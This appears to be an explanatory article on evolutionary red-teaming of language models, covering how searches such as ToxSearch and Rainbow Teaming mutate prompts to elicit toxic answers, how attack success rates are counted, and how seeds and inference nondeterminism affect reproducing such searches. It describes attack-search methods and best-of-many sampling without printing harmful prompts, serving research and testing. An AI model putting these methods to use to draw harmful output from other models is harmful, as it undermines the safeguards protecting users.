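# Reproducibility of evolutionary red-teaming of language models

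## How evolutionary search finds adversarial prompts

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". With a language model, testers mostly send prompts and examine the answers. The model under test is called the target, and a prompt that makes it produce harmful output is called an adversarial prompt.

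People can write adversarial prompts by hand, often well, but manual work is slow and limited by the tester's imagination, as Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. Automated red-teaming therefore uses a program, usually another language model, to write the prompts. Some methods train that model to produce attacks. Evolutionary red-teaming typically trains no model and instead searches over the text of the prompts. It tries some prompts, keeps those that come closest to causing a failure, makes altered copies of them, and tries again. It needs only the target's answers, so it also works on a model that a tester can reach only through a paid interface.

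### One generation of the search

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025), a system that searches for prompts that elicit toxic answers, is a convenient example because its loop is simple. The search starts from 100 questions sampled from a pool of 2,481 in public datasets of harmful questions, and every experiment uses the same 100. Each question goes to the target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. A judge then scores the answer. ToxSearch uses Google's Perspective API, a classifier that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, while other systems use a language model. The score becomes the prompt's fitness, which determines whether the prompt survives and reproduces.

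To start a generation, ToxSearch normally picks one parent prompt at random from its high scorers and one from the rest, and changes the mix when progress stalls. A second language model, the prompt generator, then writes child prompts by rewriting one parent (mutation) or merging two (crossover). ToxSearch has ten mutation operators and two crossover operators, so two parents can yield 22 children. The target answers each child prompt, and the judge scores the answer.

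In the last step, selection and replacement, the children join the population and the program compares each prompt's score with the best so far. A prompt with at least 70% of the best score counts as elite, and the program removes any prompt with 3% or less. If the best score is 0.50, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.015. A single unusually high score therefore raises both thresholds for every other prompt in the population. ToxSearch repeats this for 50 generations and returns the elites. A run is one such execution, from starting prompts to final output.

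The program picks parents at random, and the prompt generator can write different children from the same parents, which Shelar and Desell want because it widens the search. Both kinds of randomness are familiar in evolutionary algorithms. The target model's responses are also random, which is less familiar, so the same prompt can get a different fitness score when it is tested again.

### Fitness as a random quantity

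A language model does not compute a single answer to a prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), samples a token, appends it to the text and continues. The sampling temperature $T$ controls how widely it samples. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and as $T$ approaches zero the model always takes that token. A high temperature flattens the distribution. ToxSearch ran the target at a temperature of 0.7 and the prompt generator at 0.9.

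The fitness of a prompt $p$ is then

$$f(p) = J(y), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p),$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ is the target's distribution over answers to $p$, $y$ is one answer from that distribution, and $J$ is the judge. So $f(p)$ is a random variable. It has a distribution, which depends on the target's version and settings as well as on the prompt. When the judge returns only 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, one number describes the whole distribution: the success probability $s(p)$, the chance that the prompt causes the failure when someone sends it once more. A graded judge gives a mean and a spread instead. And if the judge is itself a language model that samples its verdicts, the same answer can get two different scores, which adds a second layer of noise.

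The search uses only one draw of $f(p)$ for each prompt. Shelar and Desell state that the target answers each new prompt once, with "no resampling". A year later, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) calls the score of that one answer "observed fitness" and leaves repeated sampling to future work. If a prompt with a success probability of 0.2 happens to succeed on its single trial, the record doesn't distinguish it from a prompt that works every time. Because selection keeps high-scoring prompts, it also keeps some that were merely lucky. This problem predates language models. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes it for simulated robots, where the same controller can walk well in one trial and fall over in the next, and also replaces the fixed fitness value with a distribution.

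The evaluation budget, the number of prompts a run may test on the target, limits how many times a search can send each prompt. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, allowed 1,000 evaluations per run and counted each scored prompt-answer pair as one. The *Incremental Speciation* experiments allowed 2,000 unique prompts, and a typical run took 18 to 22 hours on one data-centre GPU. The two ways of counting agree when every prompt gets one answer. With ten answers per prompt, 2,000 calls to the target would cover only 200 prompts. Drawing one answer per prompt therefore lets a run test more prompts, which seems sensible while the search is still exploring. It becomes a problem when a reader treats a surviving prompt's score, which is based on a single answer, as a measurement of that prompt.

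### The best prompts, or the best of each kind

A search that keeps only its highest-scoring prompts tends to fill its population with variants of one successful prompt. Early versions of ToxSearch, which had a fixed population size, quickly converged on a single topic. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, describe this convergence as a common weakness of evolutionary prompt search. A tester learns little more about the target model from fifty rewordings of one failure than from the first.

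Quality-diversity search instead looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* with the example of robot design. The user chooses features of interest, such as height and weight, and divides their range into cells. The algorithm picks a design at random from the filled cells, alters it, measures the speed and features of the result, and finds the cell it belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds a slower design, the algorithm stores the new one there. The output is the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a mediocre one survives until the search finds a better one for that cell, and altering it may later produce a good solution for another cell.

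In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to prompts. Their archive, the stored set of best prompts, is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. They changed the order of steps. The program first chooses a cell, favoring those with weak prompts, and a language model then writes a candidate for that cell. A judge model compares the target's answer to the candidate with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and the winning prompt stays in the cell. The judge votes several times with the two answers in swapped positions, which reduces noise in its verdicts but not in the target's answers, because the target still answers the candidate only once.

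A fixed grid requires someone to know the kinds of failure in advance. Shelar and Desell's extension, ToxSearch-S, groups similar prompts into species while the search runs. This avoids the need for a prior list, but the number of "distinct failures" it finds depends partly on how the program measures similarity. In the *Incremental Speciation* experiments, two configurations that differed mainly in that measure both reached a median fitness of 0.80 for their top 50 prompts, but one ended with a median of 55 species and the other with 2.

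Evolutionary attacks on language models began in 2023, when AutoDAN applied a genetic algorithm to whole sentences and paragraphs and GPTFuzzer adapted fuzzing, which tests software with mutated inputs. Rainbow Teaming followed in 2024 and ToxSearch in late 2025. ToxSearch has since had the successors described above, and other groups have also extended the method. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of prompt wording, and *T-MAP* (2026) uses a MAP-Elites archive to test agents, which are models that act through software tools.

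### What an attack success rate counts

The main reported result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful requests for which the judge records a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is somewhat misleading, because the rate counts goals achieved, and a single goal may have taken one attempt or several hundred. If a prompt succeeds with probability $s$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-s)^K$. For $s = 0.2$, that is 20% with one try and 59% with four.

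Both conventions can appear in the same paper. Samvelyan and colleagues report the share of archive prompts that elicit unsafe answers, which was about 92% for the two Llama models in their main experiment after 2,000 iterations. When they test specific behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, they generate four answers to each prompt and count a success if any of them is harmful. They consider this realistic because a user can also ask again. That is a fair argument, but the two figures measure different things.

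Sampling more answers to each request can greatly raise the ASR, even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. That study had reported an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the plain requests and one answer to each. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each request at temperature 2.0, counted a request as successful if any answer was, and got 0.83. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. In another experiment, on 100 prompts, they varied the target's sampling settings. The one-answer ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR climbed with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability of many prompts but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancel in the one-answer ASR,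 but the best-of-49 ASR rises because a small chance of success on each answer becomes a large one over 49 tries.

The measured ASR also depends on the judge's errors. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the target's answers are truly harmful, and the judge flags harmful answers at rate TPR and harmless ones at rate FPR. The expected one-answer ASR is then $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the targets.

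### Three claims

A red-teaming paper may make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a particular prompt causes a failure, that a search finds such failures at some rate, or that one search method beats another.

The claim *this prompt causes a failure* means that $s(p)$ is greater than zero in the notation above. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming that supports such a claim an "existence proof". It requires confidence that the failure was real, but no statistics about other prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure yields false positives with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 for an error rate of 5%. This does not establish how often the prompt works.

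The claim "this search finds such failures at some rate" is about the process that produces the prompts. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, show how much that rate can differ from the success rates of single prompts. They had a language model generate 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to a target built on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, and a smaller group worked fairly often. The average over all of them estimates the ordinary one-try ASR, but many weak attacks can produce the same average as a few reliable ones. Kaur stresses that the rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as the target. In evolutionary search, the prompts within a run also descend from one another, so estimating a rate for the search requires several runs.

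To show that one search method beats another, both success rates have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a new attack scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 answers per request for the new attack and judged the most promising, but judged only a single answer for the old one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so much of the gap could come from this difference in counting. Even with the same target, judge, budget and number of tries, a difference between two methods means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same method.

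## What it means to reproduce a random search

Both the search and the target are random, so a second team that runs ToxSearch with the same code, target and settings should expect different prompts. A different set of prompts doesn't by itself count against the original result. Whether there is a problem depends on what the first team claimed and which parts of the experiment the second team kept the same. Researchers in evolutionary computation have developed a vocabulary for these distinctions, and most of it applies to red-teaming.

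### Four levels of reproduction

*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) divides the ingredients of an experiment into artifacts, random factors and fixed factors. Artifacts are digital objects that the researchers made or the experiment generated, such as code, test problems and raw data. A random factor is a condition whose values are a random sample from many possible ones, so the conclusion can extend to untried values. The usual example is the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. A fixed factor is a condition whose values the experimenter chooses, such as the population size or the evaluation budget, and strictly speaking the conclusion holds only for those values.

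The experimenter often decides whether a factor is fixed or random. ToxSearch's starting prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, but Shelar and Desell used the same sample throughout, which makes the prompts a fixed factor. Their results therefore apply to searches that start from those prompts. To extend the results to the whole pool, they would have to draw a new sample for each run. Other factors have to stay fixed because nobody knows how to sample them without bias. López-Ibáñez and colleagues give the example of all "interesting" mathematical functions, and the set of all harmful requests seems no easier to sample.

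Their four levels follow from what a new study keeps:

- **Repeatability** keeps everything, including the random seeds, and should give precisely the same results.
- **Reproducibility**, in the narrow sense, keeps the artifacts and the fixed factors but draws new values of the random factors. It tests whether the original result was a statistical accident.
- **Replicability** also replaces the artifacts, for instance with a new program that another group writes from the published description. It tests whether the conclusion depended on the original code.
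- **Generalisability** changes the fixed factors as well, with either old or new artifacts, to find out how far the conclusion extends. If the artifacts are new, a replicability study should come first. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different outcome comes from the new conditions or from the new code.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards reproducibility badges to papers, defines its terms by the team and the set-up. A result is repeatable if the same team can get it again. It is reproduced if a different team gets it with the original artifacts, and replicated if that team develops its own. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes replicability as the most useful of these to science and the hardest to achieve. None of the definitions mentions random seeds. One team could rerun the original code with the original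 seed, another could rerun it with thirty new seeds, and both could say that they had reproduced the result. Only the second team would learn whether the result was luck. López-Ibáñez and colleagues refine the ACM definitions by leaving out the team and classifying studies only by what changed.

ACM used to define "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, so older papers should be read with some care. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped the definitions to match usage outside computing. Both definitions require the new team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision". A red-teaming paper that reports an ASR from one run without an interval states no precision, so it isn't clear what would count as obtaining the same result.

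### Random seeds and the value of exact repetition

López-Ibáñez and colleagues want authors to record and publish their random seeds so that others can repeat the computation. They also hold that the conclusions should not depend on those seeds and that a reproducibility study should vary them. These demands are compatible because a seed helps to reconstruct one run, while the conclusion is normally about what such runs tend to do.

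The advice to keep seeds goes back at least to *How Not To Do It* (Gent, Grant and colleagues, 1997), a catalogue of mistakes that seven researchers made while testing search algorithms on hard logical problems. They recommend being able to rerun everything on the same seeds, partly because comparing two algorithms on identical random problems removes much of the noise. They also describe what happens without records. One of their programs had written nothing for hours on a supposedly easy class of problems, so they assumed it had crashed, killed the job and deleted the file. The next day it happened again with new data, and they realized that a few problems in the class were extraordinarily hard. If such problems had been slightly rarer, the group might never have seen another and could not have gone back to the first. Red-teaming deliberately looks for rare events, so a tester can easily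 end up in the same position.

Members of the group also wrote the same algorithm three times, once in Scheme and twice in C, and the three programs behaved differently because the members had not agreed on what to do when several options tied for best. One program took the first option, another took the last, and the third chose at random. This made no significant difference on average, but the results differed on individual problems. At best, an independent version of ToxSearch would probably produce comparable totals but different prompts.

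Johnson (2002), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, separates a strict sense of reproducibility from a broad one. In the strict sense, the same code on the same machine gives the same numbers, which he considers not very informative. In the broad sense, someone else uses similar but distinct materials and reaches the same conclusion. He argues that testing a claim about an algorithm calls for an independent implementation, even when the original code is available. He also warns against drawing conclusions from a single run, and against rules such as "run the code for an hour", because a faster machine gets further in that time. Setting the budget in prompts, as the later ToxSearch papers do, avoids that problem.

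Eiben and Jelasity raised related concerns about evolutionary computation in the same year. López-Ibáñez and colleagues cite them for the rule that researchers should not test an algorithm on the problems they used to develop and tune it. In red-teaming, someone who tunes mutation operators on one set of harmful requests should therefore measure the ASR on another.

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, goes further than Johnson and argues that exact repetition isn't worthwhile. (He calls it "replicability", the opposite of ACM's current usage.) His example is the speed of light. In 1676 Rømer inferred that it was finite from the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io, but many astronomers preferred other explanations. Most scientists accepted the idea only after 1729, when Bradley reached the same conclusion from small shifts in the positions of stars. Bradley's observations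 ruled out the other explanations because they were so different from Rømer's, and repeating Rømer's exactly would not have done so. Drummond concludes that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first, and that exact repetition is little more than a check for fraud. He thought fraud too rare in machine learning to justify the work of packaging and reviewing everybody's code.

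López-Ibáñez and colleagues reply that exact repetition helps to find out why a replication failed. If a result doesn't hold under new conditions, researchers should try the original conditions, and if it still doesn't hold, the original artifacts and, if possible, the original seeds. The step at which the result reappears points to the cause. Gent and colleagues made this kind of diagnosis when they saw the same code perform very differently on two continents. They traced the difference to a bug that biased a random choice. Because the code was the same, they could not attribute the difference to separate implementations.

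This reply seems right, but it doesn't answer Drummond's main point, which is that a perfect repetition adds no evidence that the conclusion is true. The point is stronger in red-teaming because the tester's random seed usually doesn't control a hosted target, so the only way to repeat a run exactly may be to replay the target's stored answers. Replaying them can expose bookkeeping errors, but it can't reveal anything new about the target because the target isn't queried again.

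### Where the target fits

In a typical benchmark for evolutionary algorithms, the algorithm searches a mathematical function that always returns the same value for the same input. The function is a fixed factor, and the randomness comes from the algorithm. It is harder to classify a language model as either a fixed factor or a source of randomness.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues advise treating specific third-party software as a fixed factor when a claim relies on it. A claim about the failures of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct clearly relies on that model, so the target is a fixed factor. If it were instead an artifact, a piece of software that the experiment happens to use, replacing it with a similar model would count as a replicability study, and the claim would have to be about chat models in general. Few red-teaming results could support such a claim. Johnson points out in *Comparability* that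 even with ordinary algorithms, people test code that supposedly implements the algorithm, on a particular machine, rather than the algorithm itself. A red-teaming experiment likewise tests one program against one version of one model.

If the target is a fixed factor, the claim is easier to defend because it covers only one model version, with one system prompt and one temperature. But the target can be hard to keep fixed. Anyone can store the weights of an open model, but the provider of a hosted model may change it without changing its name. A team that reruns a search after such a change will think it is doing a reproducibility study when it is doing a generalisability study. If the ASR falls from 60% to 40%, the team can't tell whether the original figure was high by chance or the provider patched a weakness.

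A tester who wants to draw conclusions about language models in general could treat the target model as a random factor and sample several models. This requires a defined population to sample from. Many models also share ancestors or training data, so testing ten of them may provide much less information than testing ten independent models.

The target model's answers are a random factor as long as the model samples them. Setting the temperature to zero largely removes this factor, but it also narrows the claim, because a harmful answer at temperature zero doesn't establish how often the same prompt works at 0.7. For most purposes it seems best to treat the model version and its settings as fixed, and each answer as a new random draw from the model under those settings. If the model is open, one team can also give the stored weights to another.

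### What each kind of claim needs

The work required at each of the four levels depends on whether the claim is about a single prompt, the rate at which a search finds failures, or the ranking of two methods.

| Level | This prompt causes a failure | This search finds failures at some rate | Method A beats method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Score the stored answer again with the original judge | Replay the run from its seeds and stored answers | Replay the runs of both methods |
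| Reproducibility | Send the same prompt to the same target again | Make new runs with the original code | Make new runs of both original programs |
| Replicability | Send the prompt with other software and use another judge | Make new runs with an independent implementation | Write and run both methods independently |
| Generalisability | Try another model version, system prompt or temperature | Change the target, budget or starting prompts | Make the same changes and tune both methods again |

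A claim about a single prompt doesn't depend on how anyone found it, so checking it doesn't require a second search, and a hundred new runs that never find the prompt would not refute it. The claim does need re-tests, meaning fresh trials whose results played no part in selecting the prompt, partly because the judge may have flagged a harmless answer. Re-tests are also needed because models sample their answers. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every token has a probability above zero, so any prompt has some chance, perhaps tiny, of leading to a harmful answer. The claim that $s(p) > 0$ is therefore true of almost every prompt and of little use to a developer, who needs to know whether $s(p)$ is large enough to matter. A single success can't show that. A few unsuccessful re-tests don't refute the claim either, because a prompt with a success probability of 0.2 has a $0.8^5$ chance,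 about 33%, of causing no failure in five tries.

Whether a replicability study can replace the judge depends on the claim. If the claim is that the target's answer is harmful, the judge is a measuring instrument, and a human reader or another classifier can take its place. If the claim is that the answer scores above 0.5 on the Perspective API, replacing the API would change the claim. The distinction matters because red-teaming groups that use the same judge could all reproduce its errors. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recount a similar case, in which a bug in one implementation of an algorithm spread to many other software packages and may have affected the results of hundreds of papers.

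For a claim about a rate, re-testing the output of one run isn't enough, however many times one does it. Suppose a tester makes $R$ runs and collects $m$ fresh answers to the prompts from each. If the underlying ASR varies between runs with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and single answers vary within a run with variance $\sigma_W^2$, the variance of the overall average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Rm}.$$

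More re-tests shrink only the term that contains $m$. Suppose the ASR is around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. With 5,000 answers from a single run, the tester knows the ASR of that run's prompts to within a point or two, but the standard error for the search as a whole is still about 10 points. With 1,000 answers from each of five runs, it falls to about 4.5 points. Both cases use 5,000 answers, but five searches take more computation than one.

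Reproducing a ranking requires new runs of both methods, and rankings are probably the claims most sensitive to artifacts and fixed factors. López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe a bias in how researchers look for errors. The inventor of a new mutation operator checks the code carefully if the operator does badly, but is less likely to suspect a problem if it does well, so errors that favor the new method tend to survive. Errors that hurt the older method may survive too, because they confirm what the inventor expected. Rerunning the same code repeats these errors, while an independent implementation might expose them.

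Parameter settings can also change which algorithm wins a comparison. López-Ibáñez and colleagues report that rankings in competitions between programs that solve logical satisfiability problems change substantially once each program's parameters are tuned automatically. This is a good reason to follow Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues in distinguishing an algorithm from an algorithm instance, which is the algorithm with a particular population size, budget and other settings. An experiment that compares two instances supports a claim about those instances, but a few wins at one budget against one target don't establish the much broader claim that quality-diversity search beats plain evolutionary search.

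### Deciding whether a replication succeeded

A common way to check whether new runs agree with the old ones is to test whether they also show a statistically significant difference in the same direction. But the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, varies a great deal from one repetition to the next. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, calculates that after a one-tailed p-value of 0.067, the next one could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.56, even if the true effect is exactly as large as it first appeared. A bigger sample doesn't narrow this range. His *Replication and p Intervals* (2008) reports a simulation in which 25 repetitions of one typical experiment gave p-values from below 0.001 to 0.76.

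Judging a replication by whether it matches the original's statistical significance could mislead a red-teaming team. Suppose the original study finds that method A has an ASR 12 points above method B's, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 22, and the replication finds a difference of 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 18. The team would report a failed replication because only the original result is significant. But the two estimates differ by only 4 points, and the 95% interval for that difference, about −10 to 18, includes zero, so the studies don't conflict.

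Another test is whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. The choice of test can greatly change how many results count as reproduced. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97% of which had originally reported significant results. Only 36% of the replications were significant, while 47% of the original effects fell inside the replication's interval.

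Neither figure should be compared with 95%. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time, but a second estimate isn't the true value and has an error of its own. If both studies have the same standard error, $SE$, and only chance separates them, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,SE$. The chance that the original interval contains the new average is therefore

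$$P\left(|\bar{x}_2-\bar{x}_1| < 1.96\,SE\right) = P\left(|Z| < \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.834,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. So about one perfectly good replication in six lands outside. This is an average over many original studies. Cumming shows that most intervals would contain 90% or more of later averages, while an interval from an unlucky first study may contain fewer than half. Many papers plot error bars of one standard error instead, and those contain the next average only about 52% of the time.

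Replications with more runs are also more likely to fail the test. If the replication has four times as many runs as the original, its standard error is half as large, and its narrower interval contains the original estimate only about 62% of the time, even when the two estimates differ only by chance.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues therefore recommend a confidence interval for the difference between the original effect and the new one, which takes account of the error in both:

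$$(d_1-d_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}.$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the effects in the two studies, for example the gap in ASR between methods A and B. If the studies differ only by chance, the interval includes zero about 95% of the time, whatever the relative sizes of the studies. The formula assumes roughly normal errors, which is doubtful when there are only a few runs or the ASR is close to 0% or 100%. Resampling methods such as the bootstrap avoid that assumption, but they need the result of every original run, and many papers publish only averages.

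López-Ibáñez and colleagues take an interval that includes zero as a sign that the work is reproducible, which is too lenient for small studies. A replication with three noisy runs might give an interval from −40 to 45 points, which includes zero but is also compatible with the original advantage having disappeared or reversed. A better test would be for the replicating team to decide beforehand how large a difference it would regard as unimportant, say 10 points of ASR, and to call the replication a success only if the whole interval lies within that margin.

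## What a random seed fixes and what it leaves free

A team that wants to repeat a search exactly normally starts by setting the same random seed. A random number generator is deterministic, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. When an evolutionary algorithm searches a mathematical function, setting the seed is often enough to repeat the whole run. In red-teaming it usually isn't, because the seed controls only the search program's own random numbers, and much of the randomness comes from the language models that the program calls.

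### Where randomness enters a run

The search program uses its own random numbers for only a few choices, such as which parents to pick and which mutation operator to apply. The mutating model and the target each sample tokens with a separate generator, often on another company's servers, and so does the judge if it is a language model.

| Source of randomness | Does the search program's seed control it? | What would hold it fixed |
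|---|---|---|
| Choice of starting prompts | Yes, if the program draws them | A stored list of the prompts |
| Choice of parents and operators | Yes, as long as everything earlier in the run is identical | The same seed and the same history |
| Mutating model's sampling | No | A seed for each request, and a server whose arithmetic doesn't depend on other requests |
| Target's sampling | No | As for the mutating model |
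| Judge | No | Fixed weights and software for a classifier; as for the mutating model if the judge samples its verdicts |
| Order of parallel work | No | Handling the results in a fixed order |
| Time-based stopping | No | A limit on evaluations instead of time |

Once a single model answer changes, the seed no longer fixes the choice of parents. Suppose the program uses the random number 0.31 to pick a parent from 12 elite prompts, and it picks the fourth. If one answer had scored slightly higher and there were 13 elites, the same number would pick the fifth. That parent would have different children with different scores, and after some generations two runs with the same seed may have little in common.

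Sending prompts in parallel can also make runs with the same seed diverge. Programs commonly send many prompts at once and handle each answer when it arrives. Suppose two child prompts with equal scores compete for an empty archive cell, and only a higher score can replace a prompt already in the cell. The child whose answer arrives first keeps the cell, so which prompt can reproduce depends on network delays. If the children share one random number generator, the order of arrival also determines which numbers each child gets. The program can avoid both problems by waiting for the whole generation, sorting the results by child number and giving each child its own generator, though this adds some idle time.

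With a time limit, the result also depends on how fast the program runs. López-Ibáñez and colleagues note that the same program with the same seed may give different results if small fluctuations in running time determine when it stops. These fluctuations are probably larger when the program waits for a hosted model, which may respond faster at night than in the afternoon.

### Different answers at temperature zero

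At a temperature of zero, the model takes the top-scoring token and uses no random numbers, so identical prompts should get identical answers, but in practice they often don't. For its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City.

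The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. An extreme case is

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first calculation, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$, so it disappears. A language model computes each token's score by adding up long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last few digits of the score.

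According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations that generate text in a language model don't normally add numbers in whatever order a GPU's parallel cores finish. The lab therefore rejects this common explanation for why the order of addition would change between identical requests. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit.

The company instead blames batching. A server processes several users' requests together to use the hardware efficiently, and its software divides the work differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, one core might add up all the numbers for a request as $a+b+c+d$. In a small batch, that would leave other cores idle, so the software splits the sum between cores and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. The number of requests other people send therefore changes the rounding in yours. The server would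 give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but a single user can't control what others send.

A change in the last digits matters only if the two best tokens have almost equal scores. But the chosen token becomes part of the text, so one changed token can make the rest quite different. Most of the 80 versions presumably described Feynman in much the same way, and a judge would probably have scored them alike. The consequences are larger if the near-tie is between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. Evolutionary search pushes prompts from ones the model refuses towards ones it complies with, so its prompts may be near the boundary between the two more often than ordinary prompts, though this is a plausible guess and not an established result.

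Rounding also matters at higher temperatures, even if the server accepts a seed. To sample a token, the server compares a random number with the tokens' probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidates and rounding moves the boundary between them by 0.0001. The random number then has a 0.0001 chance of falling in that gap, which would change the token. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10%.

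### Repeatable inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU operations to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new operations are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In the company's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version.

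Later measurements found larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower operations, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured throughput losses of up to 74%. With a 74% loss, a 20-hour search that spent all its time generating text would take about 77 hours.

Both papers propose faster methods. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks it with a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that fails. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast operations but control the shape of the batch. Their system processes each incoming prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of constant size, filling unused places with dummy entries. Each request also has its own random number generator, so other requests don't change the numbers it gets. On three large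 models, throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant operations.

CoRun's padding wastes computation when there are few requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant version once the padded batch had more than 64 places. It might help a team re-test hundreds of prompts in bulk, but it probably wouldn't help a search that tests one prompt at a time.

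To check that the system was deterministic, Zhao and colleagues sent 32 prompts to each model, first one at a time and then as a batch of 32, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6. The tokens agreed every time. The team also required the probability of each sampled token to match exactly, which would expose a rounding difference long before it changed the text. Matching tokens alone would be weak evidence, because the answers were at most eight tokens long and the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens before they split. The team guarantees identical results only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs stay the same, so a second team with a different type of GPU may still get different answers.

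vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, includes a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of its documentation, still labels the mode as beta but lists dozens of tested models and support for chips from three manufacturers. Its example happens to use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at a temperature of 0.7, which is the target and temperature of ToxSearch. That target's answers could now be repeatable on suitable hardware, although ToxSearch would still depend on the Perspective API, a hosted judge.

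The example sends requests with a fixed seed of 42. A tester who re-tests a prompt 50 times that way gets the same answer each time and learns no more than from one test. When re-testing, each request needs a different seed, and the seeds need to be recorded.

Repeating a run exactly adds no new evidence about a search. If determinism reduces throughput by 74%, a team could complete about four ordinary runs in the time one deterministic run takes, and averaging the four would halve the standard error compared with a single run. The ordinary runs are therefore a better use of the hardware for estimating how often a search finds failures. Determinism is more useful for debugging, or for showing a developer exactly how a failure happened.

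### What hosted services promise

Hosted services offer much weaker guarantees. OpenAI introduced a seed parameter for two models in November 2023. Its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), since archived, promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". OpenAI's reference page for the same interface, *Create chat completion*, describes the parameter as a beta feature and promises only a "best effort". Responses can include a *system fingerprint*, a code for the server configuration, which helps users notice changes that might affect determinism.

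Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, makes almost the same promise. It warns that requests allowing longer answers will generally be less repeatable, as one would expect if every extra token is another chance to diverge. The seed parameter may also be disappearing. OpenAI recommends its Responses interface for new projects, but a user on its forum complains in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that this interface has no seed parameter.

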